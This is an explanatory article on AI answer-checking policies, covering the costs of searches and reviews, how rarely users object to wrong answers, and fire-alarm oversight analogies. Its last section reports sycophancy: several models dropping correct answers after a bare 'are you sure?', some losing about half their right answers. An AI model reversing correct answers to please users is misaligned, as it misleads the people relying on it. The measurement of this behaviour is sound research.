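# When an AI assistant should check its answers: stakes, cost and user objections

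## What a check is, what it costs and what can trigger it

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude answers questions with a large language model, a program that generates text from patterns learned in training. The model can state a wrong date or a faulty formula as confidently as a correct one, so the wording of an answer is a poor guide to its accuracy. To test an answer, the assistant can search the web, run a program, open the source it cited or give the answer to another model, and then revise the answer if the result contradicts it. A *check* is any such step that provides new evidence about the answer.

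Checks cost money and keep people waiting, so a company whose assistant gives thousands of answers a day needs a checking policy, a rule for which answers to check and when. The simplest rule is to check an answer only when a user complains. This is cheap and looks responsive, but it leaves wrong answers uncorrected when nobody disputes them. To compare this rule with the alternatives, the company needs to know what each kind of check can find and what it costs.

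### Six ways to test an answer

Much of the money spent on a check goes on tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for. As of late November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists the mid-priced Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. OpenAI's *Flagship models* page lists the same prices for GPT-6.1 Sol. The companies' top general models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, cost five times as much.

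Running code gives the firmest evidence when a program can compute the answer, because it produces a definite result, such as a sum or a passed or failed test. It cannot detect a program that correctly computes the wrong thing. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with and without a calculator. On plain multiplication, a successful calculator call usually removed the arithmetic error. On word problems with large numbers, some answers improved and others got worse, since the model still had to work out what to calculate. Code runs cost very little. Anthropic runs code free alongside a web search, and otherwise charges $0.05 an hour after 1,550 free hours a month, so a run billed at the five-minute minimum costs under half a cent. OpenAI charges $0.03 for 20 minutes in its smallest container, so its five-minute minimum costs three quarters of a cent.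 The code tool took about 5 seconds on average in the agent system of *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026), though a large project's test suite can run far longer.

Opening a cited source tests whether it supports the claim. Ordinary software can check whether the source exists and contains a quoted passage, but a model or a person has to judge whether the passage supports the claim, and may misread it. The lookup can't catch a mistake in the source itself, and it can't test a claim that came with no source. Anthropic charges only for the tokens, and estimates 2,500 for an average web page and 125,000 for a research paper in PDF. At $2 per million tokens, the page costs half a cent and the paper 25 cents. In *TADDLE* (2026), a system that looks for deficient AI-written peer reviews, a query to a scholarly database took about 1.5 seconds. The model then needs a few more seconds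 to read the result.

A web search can expose a fact that has gone out of date since the model's training, or one the model made up. It won't catch an error that websites repeat, a reasoning error, or a mistake about the user's unpublished affairs. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per 1,000 searches, or one cent each, plus the cost of the tokens the model reads. Google gives 5,000 searches a month free across its recent Gemini models and then charges $14 per 1,000, counting every query a request triggers. Parallel (2026), a company that sells search to AI developers, advertises $1 to $5 per 1,000 for the search alone.

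One question often takes several searches. Anthropic's *Web search tool* page gives one to three as typical for a single fact, and ten or more for a comparison. The page's sample request, which looks up the mathematician Claude Shannon's birth date, used one search, 6,039 input tokens and 931 output tokens. At list prices, that costs 1.1 cents on the small Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.1 cents on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and about 12 cents on Claude Fable 5.1. The search fee is nearly all of the cost on Haiku but only a small part of it on Fable.

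Waiting time varies more than price. Parallel quotes 0.2 to 3 seconds for a bare search, but reading the results and following them up takes much longer. In *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution*, a Google search that included browsing several pages averaged 80 seconds, a Wikipedia lookup 40 and a plain model call 3. In *Experiments in Agentic AI for Science* (2026), model calls with search averaged 49 seconds, while the other calls averaged 20 to 27. Much of this time is spent waiting for the web service, which took up 49% of the duration of web-search tasks in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026). For a casual question, a minute's wait is probably a greater burden than three cents.

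The assistant can also answer the question several more times from scratch and compare the results. If the samples disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can repeat its own mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measured this for models that turned programming problems into formal specifications. Two wrong samples shared the same wrong meaning about 25% of the time on one benchmark and 10% on another. Repeated sampling also can't supply a fact that was missing from the training data. For a 1,500-token prompt and a 500-token answer, each extra sample costs 0.8 cents at the mid-range prices. The samples can run in parallel, so together they take roughly as long as one more answer.

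A second model adds only what it learned that the first did not, which can be less than expected. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark, models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Multiple choice raises that figure because it offers few wrong answers, but shared errors still hurt voting. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

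Asking the second model to review an answer, instead of voting on it, also has limits. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the best reviewer from a different model found 58% of factual errors but under a third of the errors that depended on operational context. A reviewer that reads the 1,500-token prompt and the 500-token answer and writes 500 tokens of comment costs only 0.9 cents at mid-range prices, and more if it reasons at length first. *Held While Waiting* (2026) timed 50 calls to the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and found a median of 4.2 seconds. A stronger reviewer may well take longer.

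A person can also check the answer, using evidence that no tool has, such as professional experience, a phone call to the supplier, or knowledge of how the user's organisation works. But people get tired, and a generalist may approve a mistake that only a specialist would see. Human review has no list price, but at an assumed wage of $60 an hour, five minutes of reading costs $5, more than 150 times the price of the three-cent search. The user waits minutes at best, and possibly until the next working day.

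### Checks and reconsiderations

An assistant can also reconsider its answer. A *reconsideration* is a further turn of reasoning that brings in no new outside evidence, though to the user it can look just like a check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) includes an example, a prompt that tells the model to act as a "strict, skeptical, and meticulous critic" and flag only specific mistakes of fact or logic. The critic receives only the question and the proposed answer. If the model got a date wrong because its training data was wrong, it has no better date to compare it with when it acts as the critic.

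Reconsidering an answer can catch a dropped minus sign or a misread question, because spotting these errors takes no new information. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged answers by the small model Qwen3-4B without giving a reason. When the model had up to 1,024 tokens for its reply, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers, and overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. With at most 96 tokens, there was no gain.

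It is doubtful how far that result carries over to a leading assistant. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) reviews work by Huang and colleagues (2023), who found that models often fail to correct their own reasoning without an informative signal from outside. Li (2026), cited in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), found that weak models fix a larger share of their own mistakes than strong models do, because the mistakes a strong model still makes are harder to correct. Given that finding, the small model's 43% is more likely to be too high an estimate for a large model than too low.

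Resampling is a borderline case between a check and a reconsideration. The new samples use no information from outside the model, but each is generated without reference to the first answer, and the rate at which they disagree is new information. It is therefore reasonable to count resampling as a weak check. Review by a second model counts as a check because that model's training is at least partly a separate body of evidence. A model's review of its own answer is a reconsideration, even if the prompt calls it a check.

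### What sets a check off

In *objection-triggered checking*, the assistant checks an answer only after the user says or implies that it is wrong. Developers don't need to build a trigger, because the user detects the possible error. How well this works depends on which users object and how often they are right.

In *routine checking*, the assistant decides whether to test an answer before any user reacts to it. The simplest form is to check every answer, which takes as much effort for a film recommendation as for a drug dose. *Stakes-weighted checking* is the selective form, in which the assistant prioritizes answers whose errors would be both likely and harmful. For every answer, it estimates the chance that the answer is wrong and the loss if someone relies on a wrong answer. Roughly, a check is worthwhile when that chance multiplied by that loss outweighs the effort of checking.

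Commercial assistants already use a cruder trigger, the type of question. According to Anthropic, Claude by default searches when a request depends on current or changing information, and answers directly when it can draw on stable knowledge such as established facts or mathematics. Developers can change this behavior through their instructions. Models also differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14%, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 58%, Grok-4.3 on 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. Instructions explained part of such gaps. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions of GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat made.

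Most of these searches happen before the model drafts an answer, so they supply evidence for the draft more than they test it, but they use the same resources as checks. Stakes-weighted checking depends on both how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. Whether information changes quickly is a fair clue to whether the model's version is out of date, but not to how much harm an error would do. In the ChatGPT conversations that Amani and colleagues collected from volunteers, travel questions triggered searches more often than health questions did. That pattern makes sense as a way to avoid out-of-date timetables but is hard to defend as a way to prevent harm.

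### Missed errors, spoiled answers and a running example

A check can miss an error. The *repair rate* is the share of wrong answers that a check or a reconsideration corrects. If a reviewer finds 58% of factual errors, the repair rate for factual errors is at most 58%, and it is lower if the assistant replaces any of those wrong answers with another wrong answer.

The opposite failure is to damage a correct answer. The assistant might do this because a search turned up an outdated page or a reviewer objected to a correct line of code. The *spoil rate* is the share of right answers that a check or reconsideration turns wrong. False alarms are common enough to matter. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a cross-model code reviewer had a precision of 35.6%, so nearly two-thirds of its flags were mistaken. A false alarm spoils an answer only if the assistant acts on it, but a company that looks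 only at errors found will miss the answers spoiled this way. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) cites earlier work on self-correction that also distinguishes preserving correct answers from correcting wrong ones.

The following example, with invented figures, shows how these quantities combine. An assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, some casual, some for everyday work and a few with serious consequences.

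| Kind of answer | Answers a day | Share wrong | Wrong answers a day | Loss per error | Daily loss with no checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 7,000 | 4% | 280 | $0.10 | $28 |
| Working | 2,700 | 6% | 162 | $5 | $810 |
| Consequential | 300 | 8% | 24 | $500 | $12,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 4.66% | 466 | | $12,838 |

| Users and checks | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers to which the user objects | 15% |
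| Right answers to which the user objects | 2% |
| Cost of one check, in fees and tokens | $0.03 |
| Repair rate | 80% |
| Spoil rate | 1% |

The 24 consequential errors make up about 5% of the errors and 93% of the loss. Because right answers outnumber wrong ones by about twenty to one, even a 1% spoil rate matters. Checking all 9,534 right answers at that rate would turn 95 of them wrong.

Some of these inputs are better grounded than others. The three-cent figure is almost exactly the price of Anthropic's sample search on a mid-priced model. The 80% repair rate is plausible for arithmetic with a calculator but optimistic for most other tasks. When Wu and colleagues made GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, search before every answer on one task, 44% of its weak answers improved and 32% of its strong ones got worse. These results are only loosely comparable to the example's repair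 and spoil rates because they measure changes in graded quality, not changes between right and wrong. But they differ enough from those rates that anyone adapting the example to a real assistant should replace the rates first.

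## What is missed when only disputed answers are checked

Suppose the company in the running example checks an answer only when a user disputes it. Users object to 15% of the 466 wrong answers that the assistant gives in a day, which makes about 70 objections. They also object to 2% of the 9,534 right answers, which makes about 191 more. The company therefore runs 261 checks a day, with these results:

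| | Wrong answers | Right answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given in a day | 466 | 9,534 | 10,000 |
| Disputed, so checked | 70 | 191 | 261 |
| Undisputed, so unchecked | 396 | 9,343 | 9,739 |
| Changed by the check | 56 repaired | 2 spoiled | 58 |

An objection is good evidence that an answer is wrong. In the example, an answer has a 4.7% chance of being wrong before the user reacts and about a 27% chance (70 in 261) after an objection. Users are 7.5 times as likely to dispute a wrong answer as a right one, so an objection multiplies the odds of error by 7.5, from about 1:20 to about 1:2.7. Most objections are still mistaken, because right answers are so much more common.

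The absence of an objection is much weaker evidence. Of the 9,739 answers that nobody disputes, 396 (4.1%) are wrong. A company that treats silence as approval is relying on a drop in the error rate from 4.7% to 4.1%.

The policy leaves 85% of the errors unchecked. The checks also miss some of the others, so 410 of the 466 errors remain by the end of the day. Better checks would hardly help, because even if they repaired every wrong answer they were run on, the company would fix 70 errors instead of 56. Users dispute only three or four of the 24 consequential errors, so about 20 are never corrected.

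### How often users object

There is some evidence on both of the example's objection rates. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) comes closest to measuring the 15%. Its data come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 100,000 of the English conversations and found some kind of failure in 62,557. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. The failure was visible in 12% and mixed in 9%, so users visibly reacted to between 12% and 21% of failures.

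That range includes the example's 15%, though partly by luck. Potts and Sudhof counted misunderstood requests and abruptly abandoned conversations as failures, along with wrong answers. In 63% of the conversations, the user left after a single exchange and so never sent a second message in which to object. Among conversations with more than one exchange, the invisible share of failures fell to 50%. But wanting to object is one of the reasons people write a second message, so this doesn't show that half of all errors would come to light if people stayed longer.

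The WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the prompts to newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. The vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that was almost inevitable because the test had no user who could reply. The lower failure rate matters more for a checking policy, because as errors get rarer, a larger share of objections will be mistaken. If the example's error rate halved to 2.3% and users objected at the same rates as before, the chance that a disputed answer was wrong would drop from 27% to 15%.

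The more recent *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai, each with several exchanges, from one week in January 2026. A classifier looked for 11 behaviors that Anthropic associates with skilled use. In 85.7% of the conversations, users built on or refined an earlier reply, but they seldom asked whether it was true. They pointed out that Claude might be missing context in 20.3% of the conversations, questioned its reasoning in 15.8% and checked a fact in 8.7%. In the conversations without any refining, users questioned the reasoning only 3.2% of the time.

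These are shares of conversations, each with several answers, so the rate per answer must be lower. They also don't show how many of the answers were wrong, so they can't be used for either rate in the example. They do give a rough upper limit on how often an assistant that waits for objections would check an answer.

Users checked even less when Claude produced a finished piece of work, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. They gave more instructions beforehand, clarifying their goal in 64% of these conversations, against 49.3% of others. But they checked facts in only 5.5%, against 9.2% of others. They also questioned the reasoning less often (13% against 16.2%) and pointed out missing context less often (15.8% against 21%). This may be because polished work looks as if it needs no checking. Anthropic also notes that many of these tasks may depend more on looks or function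 than on facts, and that users may be testing the work outside the chat, such as by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

A user who runs the assistant's code, finds a bug and fixes it by hand has dealt with the error without telling the assistant. If the assistant checks only disputed answers, nothing triggers a check, and the next person who asks for similar code may get the same bug.

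Older counts of user feedback in WildChat differ widely. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for signs of dissatisfaction in 148,715 multi-turn conversations and found them in 13,582, or 9.1%. It found feedback of some kind, including satisfaction, in 12.8%. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes a much lower figure to *WildFeedback*, 38,992 of 1.02 million conversations, or 3.89%. The most likely reason for the difference is that the million includes conversations that ended after one answer. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations.

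Most of the remaining spread comes from what the researchers counted as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message in 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later ones. But they counted rephrasing a request or asking for more detail as negative feedback. A user who asks for a y-axis label on a chart isn't disputing the data. *WildReward* (2026) reports a count in between, with 17% of 10,000 follow-up messages negative, 82% neutral and 1% positive.

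A company that wants to act on objections has to decide what counts as one. If it counts only plain statements that an answer is wrong, it will miss users who show doubt by rephrasing their question. But counting every sign of dissatisfaction could trigger checks in nearly half of its longer conversations, often over matters of taste.

### How well objections single out wrong answers

The example's other assumption, that users are 7.5 times as likely to dispute a wrong answer as a right one, has less support. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, picked out WildChat conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position that the user had stated. A language model then judged whether the assistant was correct and whether the user's next message pushed back. Among users who replied, the results were:

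| What the assistant did | Pushback when judged correct | Pushback when judged incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user's position | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Endorsed the user's position | 7.2% | 12.2% |

Whether the assistant agreed with these users affected pushback more than whether it was right. Wrong endorsements drew 1.7 times as much pushback as right ones, and wrong challenges only 1.2 times as much as right ones. If users in the running example disputed answers at the rates for endorsements, they would dispute 57 wrong answers and 686 right ones. The company would then run 743 checks instead of 261, repair about 45 errors instead of 56, and find that only 7.6% of the disputed answers were wrong. With the ratio for challenges, 5.7% of disputed answers would be wrong, barely more than the 4.7% of all answers.

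Huang's rates shouldn't be put directly into the model of an ordinary assistant, because people who have stated a position have something to defend, unlike someone asking for a train time. The correctness labels are also uncertain. When a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged 150 of the challenges, pushback was 14% for correct challenges and 27% for incorrect ones, a ratio of nearly two. The true ratio for everyday factual questions may well be higher than Huang's and lower than 7.5, but nobody seems to have measured it. A company can measure it in its own records by checking a sample of disputed and undisputed answers and comparing the error rates.

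### Why errors pass unnoticed

A user has to suspect an error before objecting to it. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users of AI assistants about what kept them from giving good feedback, and one of the four barriers they identified was verifiability, or whether the user can tell if a reply is right. A user can see that a program is broken when it fails to run properly, but has to look up a court case to find out that it was invented.

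*Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Qian and colleagues, 2024) reports that an early version of Adobe's assistant for business customers gave wrong answers more than half the time, yet in surveys and feedback sessions users didn't seem to notice error rates that high. The team began to sort errors by how they looked to the user. It classed an obvious error as annoying if the user could get around it by rephrasing the question, and as frustrating if not. It gave its highest severity rating to the answer that "looks right, but is wrong", because it damages trust once people find out.

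Users rated 13% of their interactions with the Adobe assistant negatively and 11% positively, and left 76% unrated. If the error rate was over 50% during the same period, users flagged at most about a quarter of the errors, even if every negative rating was for a wrong answer. They were presumably least likely to flag the errors that Adobe considered worst.

A conversational style can make an answer's errors harder to spot. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State. The researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one prompt from a prepared list and got back false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat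 cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People who got the more conversational replies found the information more credible, even when it was absurd.

Liao and Sundar also varied the help participants had in checking the reply. Some got none, some saw a small warning icon, some could click a button to verify the information, and some had to click it before going on. When clicking was optional, nearly half did it. Trust in the assistant fell only among those who clicked, so the warning alone wasn't enough to lower it. Part of that difference may be because people who already had doubts were more likely to click. The share who check would probably be lower in daily life, because these participants knew they were testing a new product and had a button in front of them. An objection-triggered policy offers no button and depends on users to doubt the answer on their own.

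An AI answer can also remove a doubt the user already had. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. They answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could say they didn't know. Some could ask an AI model for advice, which the researchers had arranged to be almost always wrong.

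In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated with prerecorded AI replies, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the conditions without payment for accuracy, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access to AI raised it from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. The drop in correct answers means that some people must have given up a correct answer, or one they would have reached, for the AI's wrong one.

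Financial incentives helped a little. In their third experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants ten cents for each right answer, deducted ten cents for each wrong one and reminded them of this at every question. People with access to AI declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, while those without it declined 41%. The pattern was much the same in the fourth experiment, where the advice appeared automatically.

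Marcoccia and colleagues didn't measure objections, and they chose questions to make the AI fail, so the size of the effect may differ for an assistant that is usually right. But the result is directly relevant to a policy of waiting for complaints, because the people most likely to question an answer are those who were already unsure, and in these experiments most of them stopped being unsure after seeing a fluent reply. Small stakes restored only part of their caution, which is some reason to doubt that users will reliably catch errors just because the errors matter to them. Larger stakes might do more, but the experiments didn't test them.

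### Who gets the corrections

If an assistant checks its answers only when users object, two people can ask the same question and get the same wrong answer, but only the one who complains gets a correction. This is hard to defend because the evidence suggests that the people who complain tend to be those who already know the subject, rather than those who most need the correction.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a fact-check of a small set of 50 conversations. Of the twelve replies that made factual claims, nine contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as numbers that were slightly off or made-up titles credited to real authors. In two cases, the user preferred the reply with the most mistakes. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it invented something. Another asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and took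 the correct replies for propaganda. If user objections triggered checks, both users would have triggered one. Only the comics expert had found an error, and a beginner asking about the same comics would have had no reason to object.

Potts and Sudhof found that, among the most common subjects, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where many users are experts and answers are easy to test. They suggest worrying more about subjects with few visible failures, because users there may not be noticing the errors. A beginner who asks about a tax rule or a drug interaction is likely to miss errors in the answer.

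Feedback also comes disproportionately from a few users. At Adobe, a single user gave about 30% of all feedback. Among ten customer organizations, the share of interactions rated negatively ranged from zero to 24.9%, and two organizations gave no feedback at all. Clicking a rating button differs somewhat from objecting in a conversation, and feedback from an early group of business customers may be unusually uneven. Still, if Adobe had fixed only what people complained about, one person's questions would have greatly influenced what got fixed, while two organizations would have had no influence.

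There is little evidence on whether some social groups object less than others. Anthropic compared conversations in English, French, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and German and found that most of the behaviors varied by three percentage points or less. This is evidence against a large gap between languages, at least among people who hold longer conversations on Claude.ai, but it doesn't show whether people object less when they have less schooling, write in a second language or feel uneasy about contradicting an authority. Those gaps are plausible, and a company that keeps records of objections could look for them.

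Users can also learn to exploit the policy. If an objection gets them an extra search or a second opinion, they have reason to object to every answer, since typing "are you sure?" takes two seconds and the company pays for the check. Suppose that enough people in the running example start doing this to raise the share of right answers that draw objections from 2% to 10%. The company then gets 953 mistaken objections along with the 70 sound ones, and the chance that a disputed answer is wrong falls from 27% to 7%. Users who don't know to object also pay the same price as those who do, without getting their answers checked.

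Some users have a stake in a particular answer. A student may want a higher mark for an essay, or a customer may want a refund that the rules don't allow. *WildReward* describes a mild form of this, in which the model rightly refuses a sensitive request and the user complains anyway. More checks won't satisfy someone who wants a different answer, and each check could lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

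When only disputed answers are checked, people who got the same wrong answer but didn't object stay misinformed unless the company passes the correction on to them. Say that 100 people ask when a popular museum closes and the assistant gives all of them an outdated time. If 15 object, the company runs 15 searches that find the same web page. It corrects about 12 of the answers and leaves 88 people with the wrong time, although one search provided enough information to correct all 100 answers.

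If the company did share corrections, objections would work much better for common questions. If each user has a 15% chance of objecting, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 20 users will. This assumes that users notice errors independently, which is too optimistic because an error that convinces one person will often convince the next. Sharing wouldn't help with questions that only one person asks, such as whether a clause in their own lease is legal. But it would make the policy less unfair at little cost, since beginners would also benefit from experts' objections.

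### Fire alarms, police patrols and insurance appeals

Governments had to choose between waiting for complaints and looking for problems long before AI companies did. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz gave the two approaches their usual names in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), an article on how the US Congress supervises federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's actions on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups challenge an agency's decisions, and steps in when they do.

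McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress prefers fire alarms for good reasons. Patrols take up legislators' time on actions that harm nobody, and they can still miss serious violations because they only take samples. With alarms, the people affected look for violations, and Congress can concentrate on cases that somebody cares about. The same reasons apply to an AI company that doesn't want to pay for 10,000 checks a day.

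The fire-alarm argument depends on people being able to tell when something is wrong. An industry group that follows an agency's rulings has lawyers to read them and can see its own losses clearly. A person who has just read a convincing wrong answer usually has no such expert help and no clear view of the harm. McCubbins and Schwartz acknowledged that fire alarms tend to favor the interests of particular groups over those of the public at large. Checking answers only when users object similarly favors users who know the subject or like to argue.

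In US health insurance, few people appeal even when they know that a decision has gone against them. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. Insurers denied about 85 million claims from providers in their networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982, or roughly 0.3%, of these denials. Insurers upheld 66% of the denials on appeal, so about one appeal in three succeeded. Patients who lost could sometimes take the case to an independent reviewer, but only about 4% did.

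The success rate of appeals suggests that the process corrects real errors, but it doesn't show how many errors go uncorrected. Patients presumably appeal when they have a strong case or a large bill, and insurers deny many claims for administrative reasons such as duplicate or incomplete paperwork, so we can't conclude that a third of the other 84.7 million denials were mistakes. Similarly, a company that checks only disputed answers can't tell how many errors it misses.

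The number is low partly because people don't know their rights. In a 2023 survey by KFF, a health policy research organization, 51% of insured adults were unsure whether they could appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and another 9% believed that they couldn't. Among people with Medicare, 58% knew they had this right, compared with 45% of those with Medicaid and 34% of those with marketplace plans.

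Appealing an insurance denial takes far more effort than sending a message to a chatbot, so users of an AI assistant probably object more often than patients appeal. But insurers tell patients when they deny a claim, whereas users get no notice that an answer is wrong. A company can make objecting easier and tell users they can object, but that will mostly help people who already doubt the answer.

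### What can be said for waiting

The main strength of objection-triggered checking is its efficiency. In the running example, the company makes one repair for every 4.7 checks, compared with one for every 27 if it checked all 10,000 answers. It also spoils only two right answers a day, compared with 95 under full checking. Full checking would, however, repair 373 errors instead of 56. Whether the extra 317 repairs are worth 9,739 more checks depends on what the errors cost. When errors cost ten cents each, as with the casual answers in the example, waiting for a complaint may be sensible.

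Users also know things that no search can find, such as which medicines they take, what their manager agreed to last week and whether the program ran. If a programmer objects by pasting in the error message that the assistant's code produced, that message is new evidence, often better than anything a routine check would have found. Only objections that give a reason provide such evidence. Sharma and colleagues note that feedback in real conversations is often as short as "wrong", from which the assistant learns only that the user is unhappy. A bare objection can even do harm, because models sometimes abandon a right answer under pressure.

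The last point in the policy's favor is that an objection shows that somebody has read the answer and cares about it. Many answers go unused, and checking them is a waste. If people look more closely at answers that matter to them, they will dispute a larger share of the consequential errors, which a flat 15% dispute rate doesn't account for. If users of the example's assistant disputed 40% of those errors, they would catch about ten of the 24 instead of three or four, although the other 14 would still go unchecked. It is uncertain whether people do look more closely. A patient may care a great deal about a dose but be unable to judge it, and the payments in the film experiments made participants only somewhat more careful.

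Even a justified objection can come too late, because users often discover an error through its consequences, such as when a medicine causes side effects, a client rejects a bid or a train has already left. The assistant can still correct the text, and the company will record a successful repair, but the correction doesn't undo the loss. The delay matters least for casual questions and most for answers that lead people to do something they can't reverse. At the example's original rates, users dispute 3.6 of the 24 consequential errors a day, and the checks repair 2.9 of those. If half of the objections came after the user had acted, the policy would prevent harm from only one or two of the 24.

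## How an objection distorts the check that follows it

The running example gives every check the same 1% spoil rate, which is probably too low for checks that follow an objection. When such a check starts, the user has already said that the answer is wrong, and the model reads that message along with the search or test results. If the message pushes the model toward changing its answer, the check will spoil more right answers than it would have before the objection.

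A *false reversal* occurs when a model abandons a right answer after a mistaken objection. Researchers attribute many false reversals to *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. The simplest way to measure the effect is to use a *bare objection*, which contains nothing the model can look up or test.

### When reconsideration pays

In the experiment that produced the 43% repair rate, Lee asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write a reply of limited length before choosing a final option.

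When its reconsideration was limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers to exam questions and spoiled 8.4% of its right ones. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 13.6% of its right ones. Even at the higher limit, replies that were cut off spoiled 38.7% of right answers, compared with 12.4% for complete replies. Harder questions probably take longer to answer, which may explain part of that gap, but the gap is still a reason not to save tokens by cutting a reconsideration short.

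Whether reconsideration helps overall depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *c* the repair rate and *k* the spoil rate. Reconsideration then repairs (1 − *a*)*c* of all answers and spoils *ak*, so accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

This is positive when *c* > *a*(*c* + *k*), or

*a* < *c* / (*c* + *k*).

In the 1,024-token run, Qwen3-4B first answered 660 of 1,000 questions correctly. It then corrected 147 of its 340 wrong answers (43.2%) and changed 90 of its 660 right answers to wrong ones (13.6%), for a net gain of 57 answers, or 5.7 points. The break-even accuracy was 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136), or 76%, ten points above the model's initial 66%.

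At the same rates, a more accurate assistant would lose accuracy. The assistant in the running example is right 95.3% of the time. If it reconsidered all 10,000 answers at Qwen3-4B's rates, it would correct about 201 errors but make about 1,297 right answers wrong.

Disputed answers are better candidates for reconsideration because fewer of them are right. In the example, 73% are right, just under the break-even point, so reconsidering all 261 would repair about 30 and spoil 26. If users' objections identified wrong answers as poorly as Huang found they did when the assistant had endorsed the user's position, 92% of the disputed answers would be right, and reconsideration would repair 25 and spoil 93. By contrast, a check with the example's 80% repair rate and 1% spoil rate repairs more answers than it spoils as long as accuracy is below 98.8%.

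### Why some models lose more than they gain

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, got a much worse result from a similar objection. Qwen2.5-7B gave short answers to 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. After the user replied "I think that's wrong", it abandoned 71 of the right answers and corrected only 12 of the 81 wrong ones. Accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%. When the objection also named the correct answer, the model corrected 65 errors. When the user stated a wrong answer without calling the model's answer wrong, it abandoned 77 right ones.

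Larger commercial models vary just as much. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked "Are you sure?" after each of 200 mathematics and reasoning answers. GPT-5.2 lost 72 of its 133 right answers and repaired 6 of its 67 wrong ones, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 2 of 169 and repaired 7 of 31. The break-even rule can be applied to all of these results:

| Model and questions | Right at first | Repair rate | Spoil rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) |
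|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, exam questions, 96 tokens | 65.8% | 12.3% | 8.4% | 59% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, exam questions, 1,024 tokens | 66.0% | 43.2% | 13.6% | 76% | +5.7 |
| OLMo-2 7B, school science, 1,024 tokens | 76.6% | 36.8% | 12.8% | 74% | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trivia | 59.5% | 14.8% | 59.7% | 20% | −29.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, mathematics and reasoning | 84.5% | 22.6% | 1.2% | 95% | +2.5 |
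| Claude Sonnet 4.5, mathematics and reasoning | 65.5% | 14.5% | 6.9% | 68% | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.2, mathematics and reasoning | 66.5% | 9.0% | 54.1% | 14% | −33.0 |

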